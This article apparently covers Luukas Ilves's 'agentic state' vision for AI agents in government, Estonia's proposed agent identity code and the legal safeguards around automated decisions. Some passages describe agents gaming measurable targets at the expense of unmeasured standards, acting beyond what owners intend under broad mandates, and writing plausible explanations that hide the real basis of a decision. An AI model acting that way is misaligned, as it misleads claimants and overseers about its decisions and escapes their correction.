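# Luukas Ilves on AI agents in public administration

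## Who Luukas Ilves is and what he argues

Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government. He argues that AI agents will change public administration as deeply as the rise of the bureaucratic state did in the 19th century. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task by itself, using other systems, instead of only answering questions as a chatbot does. For example, an agent could complete and submit an application for a building permit, and a second agent, working for the planning authority, could check the documents against the zoning rules and draft the permit. Ilves uses the term "agentic state" for a government in which agents do much of the administrative work, towards goals that people set.

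Ilves was Estonia's undersecretary for digital and its chief information officer, according to Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. He then became an adviser on AI and digital transformation to Ukraine's first deputy prime minister. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery introduced him in that role in its October 2025 article *The Agentic State*. His newest role is on the council of Eesti.ai, where he was to lead the application of AI in Estonia's public sector from October, the business daily Äripäev reported on 29 September 2026 in *Luukas Ilves hakkab Eesti.ai nõukojas vedama tehisaru rakendamist*.

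Eesti.ai is the national AI programme that Prime Minister Kristen Michal and a group of leading entrepreneurs launched on 27 January 2026. It aims to raise the value of human labour and grow the economy through systematic use of AI. The Estonian government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026) lists education, healthcare and security as the immediate priorities. Public administration, the field Ilves has been writing about, was not among them, so his appointment gives the programme someone to cover it.

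The appointment also makes him a participant in what he describes. Even before it, he wrote about Estonia's plans for AI agents in the first person plural in *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), though he added that the essay held his personal reflections and did not represent government policy. His account of Estonia is best read as that of a well-informed advocate.

### What agents would change

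Ilves starts from disappointment with existing digital government. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) first set out the whole argument in *The Agentic State*, a white paper published in May 2025. They hold that earlier rounds of digitisation replaced paper forms and front offices with online forms, apps and portals but left the organisation of government unchanged. They call the usual result "PDFication", in which an office rebuilds a broken paper process on a screen and hardly anyone saves time.

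Part of their explanation is that conventional automation needs fixed rules and clean data, which a good deal of casework lacks. An official has to judge whether an applicant is eligible or whether an exception applies, and the facts may be spread across an old register, a scanned attachment and a colleague's free-text note. A language model can read that note, whereas a conventional program stops when a field is missing. Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding "scaffolding", software around the model that extends what it can do. Ilves and colleagues expect teams of these agents to break a large goal into smaller tasks, work across the systems of several agencies and pass only the difficult or novel cases to people. If they are right, software can take over core government work that earlier software could not do.

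The comparison with the 19th century depends on this step. They argue that bureaucracy reflected the technology and organisational ideas of the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable change in technology should bring a comparable change in the form of the state. The May paper makes this analogy in a single sentence and relies more on examples, which it groups under a set of contrasts between the present state and the agentic one.

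Ilves and colleagues contrast managing by process with managing by outcomes. Staff in a permit office today have done their job if they follow the procedure correctly, however long the applicant waits. Ilves and colleagues would instead give an agent a target, such as approving 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. The agent would choose the steps and change them as it went along. Officials would set the targets, deal with exceptions and supervise, an arrangement known as human on the loop. One difficulty is that rigorous enforcement is much harder to measure than approvals and days, so an agent tuned to the measurable parts of its target could become lax about the standards.

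The white paper also contrasts personalised and uniform treatment. Estonia and other digitally advanced countries have grouped their services around "life events" such as the birth of a child, so that a parent can register the birth and claim leave in one place. Each bundle is expensive to design, so a government builds a few dozen at most and designs them for the common case. No bundle fits the white paper's example of a single mother who is not a citizen and gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, without secure housing and in need of urgent care. Ilves and his co-authors argue that agents could assemble a service for each person on request. Someone whose house was damaged by a storm would report it once, and agents would file the insurance claim, apply for relief funds and arrange the inspection, dealing with banks, insurers, builders and public agencies.

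They add that the agentic state would be "real-time, not predictable" and would orchestrate public goods without acting itself.

People rely on uniformity and predictability when they ask whether an office has treated them like their neighbour, so these qualities are more than by-products of paper forms. Ilves also appeals to them in *Unlocking AI's potential*, an undated essay on the website of Estonia's e-Governance Academy, which recommends AI to governments because even an imperfect system can often beat human officials at "consistency, predictability and fairness". That can be reconciled with the slogan "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic" if the rules stay the same for everybody and only the language, the channel and the order of the steps vary. The May paper suggests this when it says that agents apply inclusive rules more consistently than people do. But the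 slogan blurs the distinction between the rules and how an office applies them, and that distinction is difficult to maintain wherever the law leaves an official discretion, because there the choice of treatment is itself the decision.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) cites Ilves and colleagues for the idea that agents can shorten procedures by working across mismatched data sources and administrative systems. The same passage calls the reliability of agents in public-sector settings a significant concern. It adds that people may contact the state far more often when agents make it easier to do so, which counts against hopes of a lighter workload.

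### From an essay to a framework

The idea took shape over several texts. *Unlocking AI's potential* is a general case for AI in government, and agents appear in it only in passing, as tools that private companies have begun to use for procurement and hiring. Ilves counts more than 140 uses of AI in the Estonian government and holds up Singapore and wartime Ukraine as other examples. He is frank about public doubts: surveys in Estonia found broad support for AI that makes services more convenient, yet most respondents hesitated to take people out of decision-making. His answer is openness about data, algorithms and results, together with a reminder that doing without AI has costs as well. ("You can't bribe a computer" is the line he quotes.)

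The essay also contains an early version of his later emphasis on outcomes. Ilves writes that an algorithm has no values until somebody gives it some, so a government must first decide what it wants from a service and which trade-offs it will accept. This is demanding because legislatures often pass laws with conflicting aims and leave officials to balance them case by case.

In the May paper, Ilves and colleagues cite "The end of bureaucracy" (2025) on how much governments gain from using technology well. They write that governments that have mastered technology outperform the rest by multiples in savings, efficiency and service outcomes. This claim predates agents and does not depend on them.

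Ilves was the lead author of the May paper, a "Version 1.0" intended as a starting point for discussion, with Manuel Kilian, Tiago C. Peixoto and Ott Velsberg as contributors. It carries the name of the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which Kilian directs and which the World Economic Forum and the German organisation GovTech Campus Deutschland founded in 2024. The paper divides government into ten "functional layers", from service delivery to procurement. For each layer it gives a critique of current practice, a vision and a list of open questions, such as whether the right to deal with a human should be absolute and at what point an agent's output becomes a legitimate public act.

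Ilves and Kilian released the enlarged version, with more than 20 contributors, on 9 October 2025 at the Tallinn Digital Summit. The contributors named by ComplexDiscovery include Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister; Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States; and Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's minister of justice and digital affairs. Defense One (2025) described the group behind the paper as an Estonia-based digital-innovation group with members from governments and from institutions such as the World Bank. Kilian recommended the paper on the grounds that its contributors came from countries that had delivered digital transformation. They know how government technology gets built, but several also had programmes of their own to promote, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

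The October paper has twelve layers in two groups:

- **Implementation**, where agents do visible work: public services, internal workflows, policy and rule-making, regulatory compliance, crisis response, and procurement.
- **Enablement**, which makes that work possible: agent governance, data and privacy, technical infrastructure, cybersecurity, public finance, and people and leadership.

Nine of these layers carry over from May, with the earlier leadership and workforce layers merged into one. Agent governance, cybersecurity and public finance are new as separate layers.

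Agent governance matters most for anyone who doubts the project. In the May version, accountability appeared mainly as a set of questions, plus a short passage on technical infrastructure that would link each agent's actions to a responsible person or body. The October version proposes mechanisms for accountability. ComplexDiscovery lists cryptographic audit trails (records that nobody can alter unnoticed), structured explanations of what an agent decided, and clear paths for passing a case up to a human. Boost's *Layer 5* (2026), a company blog post about the same part of the framework, mentions a registry of agents, kill switches, a history that lets officials reverse actions, and rules published as code alongside the laws they encode. An online summary, *Vision Paper*, describes a legal framework that ties agents' actions to authorised officials and an appeal framework for citizens.

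These are the right components, or at least the ones a sceptical lawyer would ask for, but it is unclear whether they work together. Boost looked for a system in live use that records what an agent decided about a person, on what basis, and how that person can challenge it, and had found none by June 2026. The deployments that the October paper offers as proof are also more modest than its vision. In Estonia's e-Justice portal, for instance, software classifies and routes documents, which is useful but well short of deciding a case.

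Since then Ilves and his partners have turned the paper into a continuing project. The Agentic State's *Observatory* tracks government initiatives with AI agents and sorts them by layer. An automated pipeline updates it daily, and its operators warn that AI assesses the entries and may get them wrong. Ilves's own essays have moved towards Estonian practice. In *Built for Delegation*, published on 7 August 2026, he defends the government's proposed agent code, a separate identity number for the agents that act for a person, as a modest extension of arrangements Estonians already use. He had earlier forecast the end of the bureaucratic state, but here he reassures readers that little would change in law. The two positions are compatible, since large changes can begin with small extensions, but the August essay is easier to check against events than the forecast.

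### What the papers assume and leave out

In the May paper, Ilves and colleagues say they assume only tools that were already in use or that leading AI companies and research organisations were publicly developing, and they rule out speculation about breakthroughs. They admit to being "relatively optimistic" about how reliable the tools will become. They also assume that public institutions will keep their existing functions and that human psychology and social structures will stay largely the same. The promised revolution is therefore narrower than the comparison with the 19th century suggests. It would change how the state does its work but leave its functions almost unchanged.

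The May paper does not cover the governance or regulation of AI in depth, including safety and ethics. It leaves out the wider economic and social disruption that AI may bring and its effects on politics and the media. It gives no timelines. It also omits international standards, AI's environmental impact, and the questions of supply and sovereignty that arise when a state runs on models it does not control.

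Some of these omissions do no harm in a short guide for practitioners, but the omission of governance did. In the paper's summary, Ilves and his co-authors promise that administrative costs will collapse "with full auditability", and keeping that promise depends on governance, which they had set aside.

The October paper filled much of this gap with its layers on agent governance and cybersecurity. For international cooperation, its launch brought a platform for shared standards, supported by the World Bank and the Berlin centre. The other gaps remain more visible. None of the twelve layers is devoted to sovereignty, social disruption or the effect on politics, and none is a timetable. Ilves and Kilian nevertheless warn governments that they have less time to choose than many leaders recognise, and that delay would leave them with systems built by others for commercial ends. Without dates,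 a minister can do little to test that warning. It also encourages haste, although Ilves himself has written that governments that move too quickly, without checks, may amplify bias and lose public trust.

Ilves writes for ministers and senior officials. The May paper is a guide for "today's policymakers and practitioners", and The Agentic State, the project's home page, addresses "public leaders". Under his proposal, they would have to do three things. First, they would have to open public services to agents, so that the software a citizen or firm chooses can deal directly with registers and offices. Second, they would have to hand decisions to agents lawfully, which means settling who answers for a decision that no official made. Third, they would have to find out whether the result is better than what it replaced. Ilves and colleagues suggest possible measures for this, including the time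 a service takes, the cost of each transaction, public trust, and the delay between passing a law and fully implementing it, but they leave the choice open.

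## Opening public services to AI agents

Ilves and his co-authors want public services to be tailored to each person's case when the person needs them. Ready-made life-event bundles cannot do this, largely because of their cost. Even in Estonia, which is small and has good registers, reworking the services for one major life event has cost millions of euros, mostly for labour, according to the May 2025 paper. A standard insolvency bundle would also treat a failed start-up whose founder has several other companies the same as a family firm that closes in a recession after generations in business, although the two need different help.

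### Services that assemble themselves

Under the alternative, agencies would offer their services in small parts, each doing one job, such as confirming an address or paying a grant. An agent would pick the parts a case needs and put them in order. It would work within the existing eligibility rules, support thresholds and reimbursement amounts, and could not change the law or the budget.

Ilves and colleagues expect "endlessly customised services at zero marginal cost". That is too optimistic, because running a model costs something each time, though probably much less than an hour of a caseworker's time. Testing is the bigger problem. Designers can test a fixed bundle before launch, and it then works the same way for every parent. A service that an agent puts together for one person may never have run before, so any faults may first appear when somebody who needs the money is relying on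 it.

The agents would also offer people services they had not requested. Today a proactive service, which the state starts without waiting for an application, usually depends on a fixed trigger, such as an approaching deadline that prompts a reminder. An agent could instead look for people who would benefit from a new training programme, write to them, and learn which messages work for whom. It could notice that someone is stuck halfway through a benefit application and offer a phone call. When someone requests a permit, it could offer to update their entry in the business register. Ilves and colleagues liken this to cross-selling by private companies and add that it must not become intrusive.

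Such offers could do a lot for people who miss out on support because they have never heard of it. But they also require the state to search the records of people who haven't asked it for anything. One safeguard in the paper is a "data fiduciary", an agent that keeps an up-to-date picture of one person's eligibility, preferences and risks, with that person's consent and under a duty to serve them. However, people who have never heard of a benefit are probably also the least likely to have consented to such an agent, so a government would have to choose between reaching them and getting their consent first.

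### The storm-damage example

The paper lists the tasks that would follow a report of storm damage to a house but does not work through them. In practice they might run like this:

1. The agent establishes who is asking, which house they mean and whether they own it. Where public registers hold the answers, it can look them up instead of sending the owner a form.
2. It files the insurance claim. It has to find the policy, describe the damage and attach photographs, and it does all this in the owner's name, towards a private company.
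3. It applies to the relief fund. The fund's rules settle whether the house qualifies and for how much. They may subtract whatever the insurer pays, so the agent has to keep the two applications consistent.
4. It books an inspection, preferably before a builder starts work and removes the evidence, and sends the findings to the insurer and the fund.

The plan can work without a new benefit or a law about storms, but it needs organisations with different interests to cooperate. An insurer that wants to pay out less has little reason to make its systems easy for a claimant's software to use.

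Each organisation also has to know whether the program acts for the owner and how far its authority goes. For example, it may be allowed to ask for a settlement but not to accept one. The answer depends partly on whose agent it is.

### State agents and personal agents

Ilves and colleagues expect several models to coexist. Governments could build trusted agents for their citizens, or people could use personal agents from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Apple, or run their own. They leave open whether the state should treat personal agents as endpoints, "like browsers", or build for them directly. If an agency treats an agent like a browser, it can keep its web pages, and the agent clicks through them as a person would. This costs the agency little, but the agent may make mistakes when a page is redesigned, and the agency may not notice that it is dealing with software. Building for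 agents means giving them an interface for sending requests straight to the agency's systems, which is more reliable but more expensive.

A state-built agent could serve everyone, and people would at least know whom to complain to, although responsibility for the state's own agents raises legal problems of its own. But the state would have a conflict of interest. In the storm example, the government would be advising the owner on what to claim from a relief fund that it also has to keep within budget. A personal agent avoids this conflict, but the company behind it has commercial interests.

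Personal agents also cost money, and Ilves and colleagues ask whether access to public services will become unequal if only some citizens can afford the best ones. They suggest possible remedies: open interfaces, places to test agents, and a basic public agent for everyone. They present these as questions and offer no evidence on how large the gap might be.

How much the gap matters probably depends on the service. Well-off people already pay accountants and lawyers to deal with the state, and a cheap agent could give others some of the same help. If the law entitles every qualifying household to a fixed child benefit, a neighbour's better agent does no harm. But if a relief fund has a fixed budget, a faster or more persuasive application takes money from somebody else, especially if agents flood the fund with claims. A basic public agent would help people who would otherwise not apply, but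 they would still be at a disadvantage to applicants with better help.

### The personal code and the mandate

*Built for Delegation* focuses on personal agents and what they need before an Estonian authority can deal with them properly. Ilves begins his answer with the personal code, the eleven-digit number that registers and firms use to identify each resident.

Ilves describes the Estonian personal code as "an address, not a lock". State registers, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file their records under it, so two systems exchanging data can match records about the same person. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger who learns it cannot log in or sign anything with it. Estonians also have credentials, which a person presents to prove something. These include the ID card and the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, all of which work with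 secret keys and PINs. Discussions of digital identity abroad usually concern credentials of this kind.

Estonians routinely use these addresses to act for one another. Parents look up their children's prescriptions, and adults manage their elderly parents' affairs through the health portal. In a company's bank account, one employee may view, another may prepare payments, and only a board member may approve large sums. Each arrangement rests on a mandate, a machine-readable record of who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. The person who grants the mandate often signs it digitally.

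Estonia already runs a system for managing mandates, called Pääsuke. According to the definitions in a legal opinion published by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA, 2026), some bodies supply Pääsuke with data about mandates, and others let people use those mandates in their own services. If agents' mandates went through Pääsuke, they would be useful only at services that had connected to it.

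Ilves compares AI agents with an accountant, who files a company's taxes under her own identity, using access rights the company has granted her. The tax authority can therefore tell that she is not the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. Software doing the same work cannot be given its own identity and access rights in this way, so it logs in as the owner. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, similarly writes that the government's plan is meant to let people use a bot without handing over their whole digital identity.

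### A tax return with and without an agent code

Suppose a self-employed translator wants a bookkeeping agent to file her income tax return. The agent has matched her invoices with her bank statements and worked out the figures.

Today she would log in to the Tax and Customs Board's portal with her own Smart-ID and let the agent take over. The board's records would show that the translator had logged in, opened her return and filed it. If she also had the right to file for a friend's company, the agent could reach that company's records too. This is already technically possible. In March 2026, three months before the government announced its plan for agent codes, a demonstration showed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, paying Estonian taxes.

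Under the design Ilves describes, she would first obtain an agent code, a second number that a register links to her. She would then issue a mandate from her personal code to the agent code. The mandate might let the agent view her income data and prepare and file this year's return, and might expire at the end of the filing season. The agent would log in with the agent code, and the portal would look up the mandate and accept the return. The portal would refuse if the agent then tried to change the account for her refund or open the friend's company.

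| | Agent uses her login | Agent uses an agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears to act | The translator | Software acting for the translator |
| What it can do | Everything she can do | View her income data, prepare and file one return |
| When its authority ends | The board has no date | On the date in the mandate |
| How she stops it | She ends the session or blocks her own login | She withdraws the mandate and keeps her login |

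She could also let the agent prepare the return but file it herself. The Government of Estonia's June 2026 announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, describes similar levels of permission. An agent might only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit.

A mandate restricts what an agent can reach but doesn't improve the quality of its work. An agent with permission to file a tax return can still claim the same deduction twice. Mandates also depend on people setting them carefully. Ilves shows that he can grant more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Few people will study that many options, and many will be tempted to allow everything.

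### From Ilves's design to the bill

Ilves calls the agent code a "linked machine identity". It would have the same format as a personal code but come from a visibly different series, provisionally numbers beginning with 9, and be listed in a separate register. Using the same format would presumably spare agencies a good deal of rebuilding, since their databases can already store eleven-digit codes.

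The code would belong to a person and would not identify any one program. Ilves takes this point from Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer of the Estonian state. Kotka's reasoning is that a person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, and a register of programs could not keep up. It is easier to maintain one lasting identity that any software the person uses can act through. The disadvantage is that a tax official who sees the code learns whose software is acting but not necessarily which software, and that could matter when something goes wrong.

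Ilves wrote the essay partly to correct the press. Bloomberg's headline had said AI bots would get "legal rights", and a former minister had written of the first official non-human member of society. Ilves, who was not speaking for the government, replies that Estonia is "not (now) aiming to grant agents new rights or legal personhood", which leaves open whether it might do so later. The government's own wording contributed to the misunderstanding. It had announced "digital identities for AI agents", and Prime Minister Michal called the code an "AI personal identification code" in a post quoted in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026).

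Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry and a former head of Estonia's e-Residency programme, is in charge of the bill. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) argued for closing an "accountability gap" before companies rely on agents. Companies were then removed from the bill. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported on 26 October that the original plan would have let individuals and companies register agents, with several per person, while the narrower draft lets only individuals register, with one agent each. The government would see how this worked before going further.

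Individuals may lose little under the narrower bill. If "one agent" means one code under which a person can run any software, it matches the single linked identity in Ilves's essay. If it means one program, Kotka's objection applies. Companies would clearly lose out. The accountant in Ilves's comparison works for a company, and a company that wanted software to do her job could not register it.

### The objections of October 2026

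Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of comments on the draft, calling it incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. The company warned that the draft could be dangerous if adopted unchanged and advised ministries not to approve it.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, raised the security objection. He told the public broadcaster ERR, whose report Daily Baltic summarised, that registration under the bill does not make an agent secure. The agent also needs strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If its protection is weaker and users give it broad authority, the security of the whole system could fall. An attacker who took over a weakly protected agent would gain every power its owner had granted, without having to break the owner's Smart-ID.

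According to Daily Baltic, Vahtras replied that people already use agents to read their email, check bank balances and buy flights, and sometimes give them credit card details, so the state needs to regulate agents. She added that the code would not give an agent its own identity and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her point about present risks is fair, since an agent with its owner's full login is hardly safe either. But it does not answer Ansper's question about how the agent would prove that it was entitled to use the code.

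Ilves published his essay in August, before these objections, but it partly anticipates them. He describes the linked identity as one that software can "authenticate as and act through", so his design assumes the authentication that Ansper found missing. On this point, Cybernetica objects more to the draft law than to Ilves's idea. A government that adopted the number without authentication would be building something weaker than he proposed.

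Critics also warned that the bill would miss its own aims. The government wants to make clear whether a person or an agent is acting, and to ensure that what agents do is safe, controlled and traceable to a particular person. The draft lets people register a code, but someone who finds registration a nuisance can still lend the agent a Smart-ID login, and the tax board will be unable to tell the agent from its owner. The code would identify the agents of careful people, who are probably not the main concern. A service might change this by making the agent code more convenient than a borrowed login, or by detecting automated behaviour, but a register alone does neither.

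Traceability is also limited, because a register can show whose agent filed a return without showing that the owner approved that filing. Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Code for AI*, calls the question of who authorised an action the harder one. A narrow mandate mostly settles it, but under a broad mandate an agent can go beyond what its owner wants while staying within its formal powers.

The ministry allowed 12 days for consultation, and the minister wanted to speed the law up, as the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости reported in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). By 19 October practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had all criticised the draft, while the other ministries had not commented. The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it by the deadline. Twelve days is a short time to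 consult on a change to identity infrastructure that banks and pharmacies also depend on. The government's best defence is its plan to begin with one agent per individual and then review the results, because mistakes in a small trial are easier to undo. That defence would be stronger if the trial used the authentication Ansper asked for from the start.

### Approval by the government

The government approved the bill, which amends the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026, less than three weeks after Cybernetica's objections were reported. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

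Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to approve the amendment and does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Until the amendment passes, the translator who wants help with her tax return has to give the agent access under her own name.

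## Handing decisions to AI agents and keeping them lawful

Even when an agent has a mandate to submit an application, the right office still has to decide it. Ilves and colleagues want software to take most of these decisions. Estonian authorities already make some legally binding decisions automatically, without an official deciding the case. Nyman-Metcalf (2026), in *Estonia*, reports that the Unemployment Insurance Fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. The May 2025 paper goes further by proposing agents that would also interpret evidence, choose their own steps and use judgment.

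### From a target to a decision

Leaders start by setting a measurable target. The paper's examples include approving 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days, deciding routine benefit claims with more than 97 per cent accuracy, and issuing business licences in real time to help cut the time it takes to set up a business by 75 per cent.

Suppose a woman claims a housing benefit and attaches a scanned lease. An agent reads the lease, looks up her income and household in the registers, and compares them with the conditions in the law. If the case is routine, the agent awards the benefit and sends her an explanation in plain language. If the lease names a tenant who is registered at another address, the agent flags the case and an official takes over. Officials also oversee high-value decisions and revise the agent's target when it leads to bad results.

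Ilves and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce corruption, because officials have less room to sell favours when decisions are fully logged. That is plausible for permits and licences, although whoever writes the agent's instructions gains some of the same power.

Checking whether an agent meets the paper's 97 per cent accuracy target can be difficult, because somebody has to know the right answer to each claim. That is easy when a benefit depends on age, but two experienced officials may disagree about whether a person has made a reasonable effort to find work. The paper also does not compare the target with officials' own error rate, so it is unclear whether reaching the target would be an improvement.

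### Humans in the loop and on the loop

In the housing example, officials are on the loop, as supervisors. With a human in the loop, a person would approve each decision before it took effect. Pilving and Mikiver (2020), in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, describe a mixed arrangement, in which software checks whether it can settle a tax refund claim itself or has to pass it to an official. (A kratt is a creature from Estonian folklore that does its master's work, and Estonians use the word for AI.)

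Ilves and colleagues prefer to have people on the loop, partly because approving each case takes a lot of staff time. If each review took 15 minutes, 100,000 claims would need 25,000 hours, or about 15 officials working for a year. An official who approves hundreds of similar files may also stop reading them, and then the signature adds delay without protecting anyone. Ilves and colleagues ask when human review becomes "an unnecessary overhead" and whether, in some areas, anyone who insists on it should have to justify it. They do not settle either question.

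Whether to keep an official involved in a decision should depend on whether the authority can undo a mistake. It can correct a wrong tax refund the following year, so it seems fair to ask what human review adds there. When a mistake is irreversible, such as demolishing a house or felling a forest, whoever wants to remove the official should have to justify it.

The paper treats an absolute "right to a human" as an open question. It suggests that people who ask for an official might accept a longer wait or "a threshold cost", so that heavy use of the right does not make automation unviable. A longer wait is defensible if officials are scarce. A charge is much harder to defend, because the people with the most reason to ask for an official are those whose cases the software handles worst, and they would be paying for the software's faults.

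### What 97 per cent accuracy would mean

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. If an office decides 100,000 benefit claims with 97 per cent accuracy, it gets 3,000 wrong. A random check of 5 per cent covers 5,000 claims and finds about 150 of the errors, leaving about 2,850 to stand unless something else catches them.

The random check is still useful because a sample that size would measure the error rate to within about half a percentage point, but it corrects only one error in twenty.

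Appeals would have to catch many of the remaining errors, but only people who are wrongly refused have a reason to appeal. If the errors split evenly, about 1,425 of the uncaught ones would be undeserved awards that nobody appeals, and the other 1,425 would be wrongful refusals. If one in five of the wrongly refused claimants appealed, the office would learn of about 285 wrongful refusals.

Targeted checks would therefore have to find the undeserved awards as well as the refusals of people who give up. If half of the errors were in the most unusual tenth of the files, checking those 10,000 files would uncover 1,500 errors, ten times as many as the random check for twice the work. But it is hard to know which files to check, because the agent flags only the cases it recognised as unusual, and a file it got wrong with high confidence looks like a routine one.

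Pilving and Mikiver point out that the same error rate produces more wrong decisions as the number of decisions grows. Software also tends to repeat its errors. If an agent used across the country misreads a rule, the mistake affects everyone's files, not just those handled by one official. But once the office finds such an error, it can search for all the affected files and reopen them together.

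### Continuous compliance and self-adjusting rules

Ilves and colleagues would apply the same approach to companies. A certificate today may show only that a firm followed the rules on one day two years ago. An agent with access to the firm's live data could check compliance continuously and send the regulator a yes or no, without handing over internal records. Regulators could then cautiously relax rules whose large safety margins are there to allow for imperfect compliance.

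The paper specifies a "verifiable, tamper-resistant algorithm" for this job. That protects the program but not its input data, so a firm seeking approval can still put its pollution sensor in the wrong place. The paper also raises, but does not answer, the question of what would prevent runaway enforcement if agents could issue fines in real time.

Under the most radical proposal, legislators would set broad goals, and agents would adjust specific thresholds and requirements in the rules "with limited or no human intervention". For example, a city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below harmful levels at the lowest total cost. But that could mean households with old stoves pay for nearly everything, and deciding who pays is a large part of what legislators do. Rules also need to stay the same long enough for residents to follow them. The paper suggests executive agencies,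 which already make rules below the level of legislation, as a possible place to experiment, and it raises the question of how a government would reverse a change that misfired.

### The four safeguards

The May paper lists four things that a legal framework for such agents "might include":

- **Logged reasoning:** an authority can trace every decision back to the agent's reasoning steps.
- **Human override:** people can contest or overrule high-risk decisions while the system is running.
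- **A responsible party:** the law ties every agent to a person or institution.
- **Published results:** services report their fairness, error rates and quality over time, and not only at launch.

Logged reasoning may be the strongest of these, but only if the log shows what produced the decision. In 2020 Pilving and Mikiver wrote that robots could not yet explain their decisions, and that learning algorithms become more opaque as they become more efficient. Language models can now write fluent explanations, but these are also generated text, and nothing in the technique guarantees that the written steps produced the decision. A model could refuse a claim because of a statistical association with the claimant's district and then write a lawful-sounding paragraph about her income.

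Officials can invent reasons afterwards too, and courts deal with this by comparing the reasons with the file. With software, an authority can also submit the same claim several times, changing only the district. If the outcome changes with the district but the written reasons never mention it, those reasons are not a true record of the decision. A log of the registers the agent consulted, the documents it opened and the version of the rules it applied is more dependable, because ordinary software can record these without relying on the model's account. Written reasons are still worth keeping because a claimant needs something to argue against, but they are weak evidence of how the agent decided.

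The override also has a gap, because it covers only high-risk decisions and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. A refusal that is minor for the office may cost the claimant a month's rent. Requiring a responsible party is the easiest safeguard to put into law. The proposed agent code would partly serve the same purpose for agents that act for citizens.

Ilves and colleagues would let governments rent computing power and build shared components with companies, but they say the layer that holds the encoded law, the register of agents, audit, redress and the kill switches "must remain under public ownership and stewardship". This principle is sound, but the paper's chapter on procurement makes it hard to keep. There they propose paying suppliers for results, such as each building permit processed within five days with at least 97 per cent statutory accuracy. They write that such a contract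 bundles "decision-logic, delivery and assurance" in one service. A supplier that makes the decisions, is paid for them and checks their quality would be doing much of what Ilves and colleagues want to keep in public hands.

### The Päraküla felling permits

Estonia's Supreme Court has already ruled on what happens when an automated system overlooks something the law requires. Pilving, who chairs the court's administrative law chamber, writes in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* that the Environmental Board uses software to process tens of thousands of felling permits a year and can issue one within seconds.

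The dispute concerned 2021 permits for clear-cutting near the village of Päraküla, in a core area of the "green network", the connected natural areas that Estonian planning protects. ERR News' *Estonia's top court* counts four permits, while the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* mentions ten felling notices that the Board registered in May 2021. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting the area, which left the Board with broad discretion. The software issued the permits without assessing the needs of green network areas because nobody had programmed it to consider them.

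A local association challenged the permits and lost in two lower courts. The Supreme Court overturned those rulings and found the permits unlawful. Vaarmari and Palts date the decision to 28 September 2023 in *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal*. The court held that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its system's decisions and must ensure that the data are accurate, complete and up to date. If the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements, a person must take part. In Pilving's summary, authorities may automate standard discretionary decisions, but a human official must decide complex or atypical cases.

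The court refused to treat the ruling as grounds for suspending all felling permits in the green network, a step it considered a disproportionate restriction of freedoms. It did not reject automation in general.

The Board's software followed its instructions. If the Board had measured accuracy against those instructions, the Päraküla permits would have counted as correct, and officials checking at random with the same criteria would have passed them. Published error rates are little help against this kind of fault, because the fault is in the standard used to measure errors. In this case, an outside association with the right to sue found it.

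The case partly supports Ilves. The Board used an expert system, which applies rules that people have written in advance. An agent that could read the local plan might have noticed that the conditions were missing and called an official. However, its instructions would have had to reward doing so, and a target based on speed discourages it.

The court also faulted the Board for not informing the public before issuing the permits. Publishing the notice in the information system would have been enough, with perhaps a week or ten days for objections. Ten days is all the time Ilves's sample target allows for a construction permit. The ruling concerned felling, but an agent working to any such deadline would have reason to treat public notice as a delay.

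Another of Pilving's cases shows what more flexible software could improve. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit online, but the police portal rejected his application because he was still waiting for a psychiatrist's certificate. The Supreme Court excused his late application because Estonian law requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them. The majority did not find the portal's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them, a job that would suit an agent well.

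### The reform of the Administrative Procedure Act

Estonia has so far authorised automated decisions field by field, in laws on matters such as tax and unemployment insurance. Nyman-Metcalf finds neither a general rule allowing them nor a general restriction. The government planned to send parliament a bill for a general rule by June 2020, and a later bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended. In April 2026 the government approved a new bill, which amends the Administrative Procedure Act.

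The Riigikogu's constitutional committee settled its version on 4 June 2026. According to the minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026), the members disagreed mainly about discretion, where the law lets an authority choose between outcomes. Under the committee's text, an authority may make a discretionary decision without an official's direct involvement only if a special law, and not just the general act, allows it and sets out the procedure.

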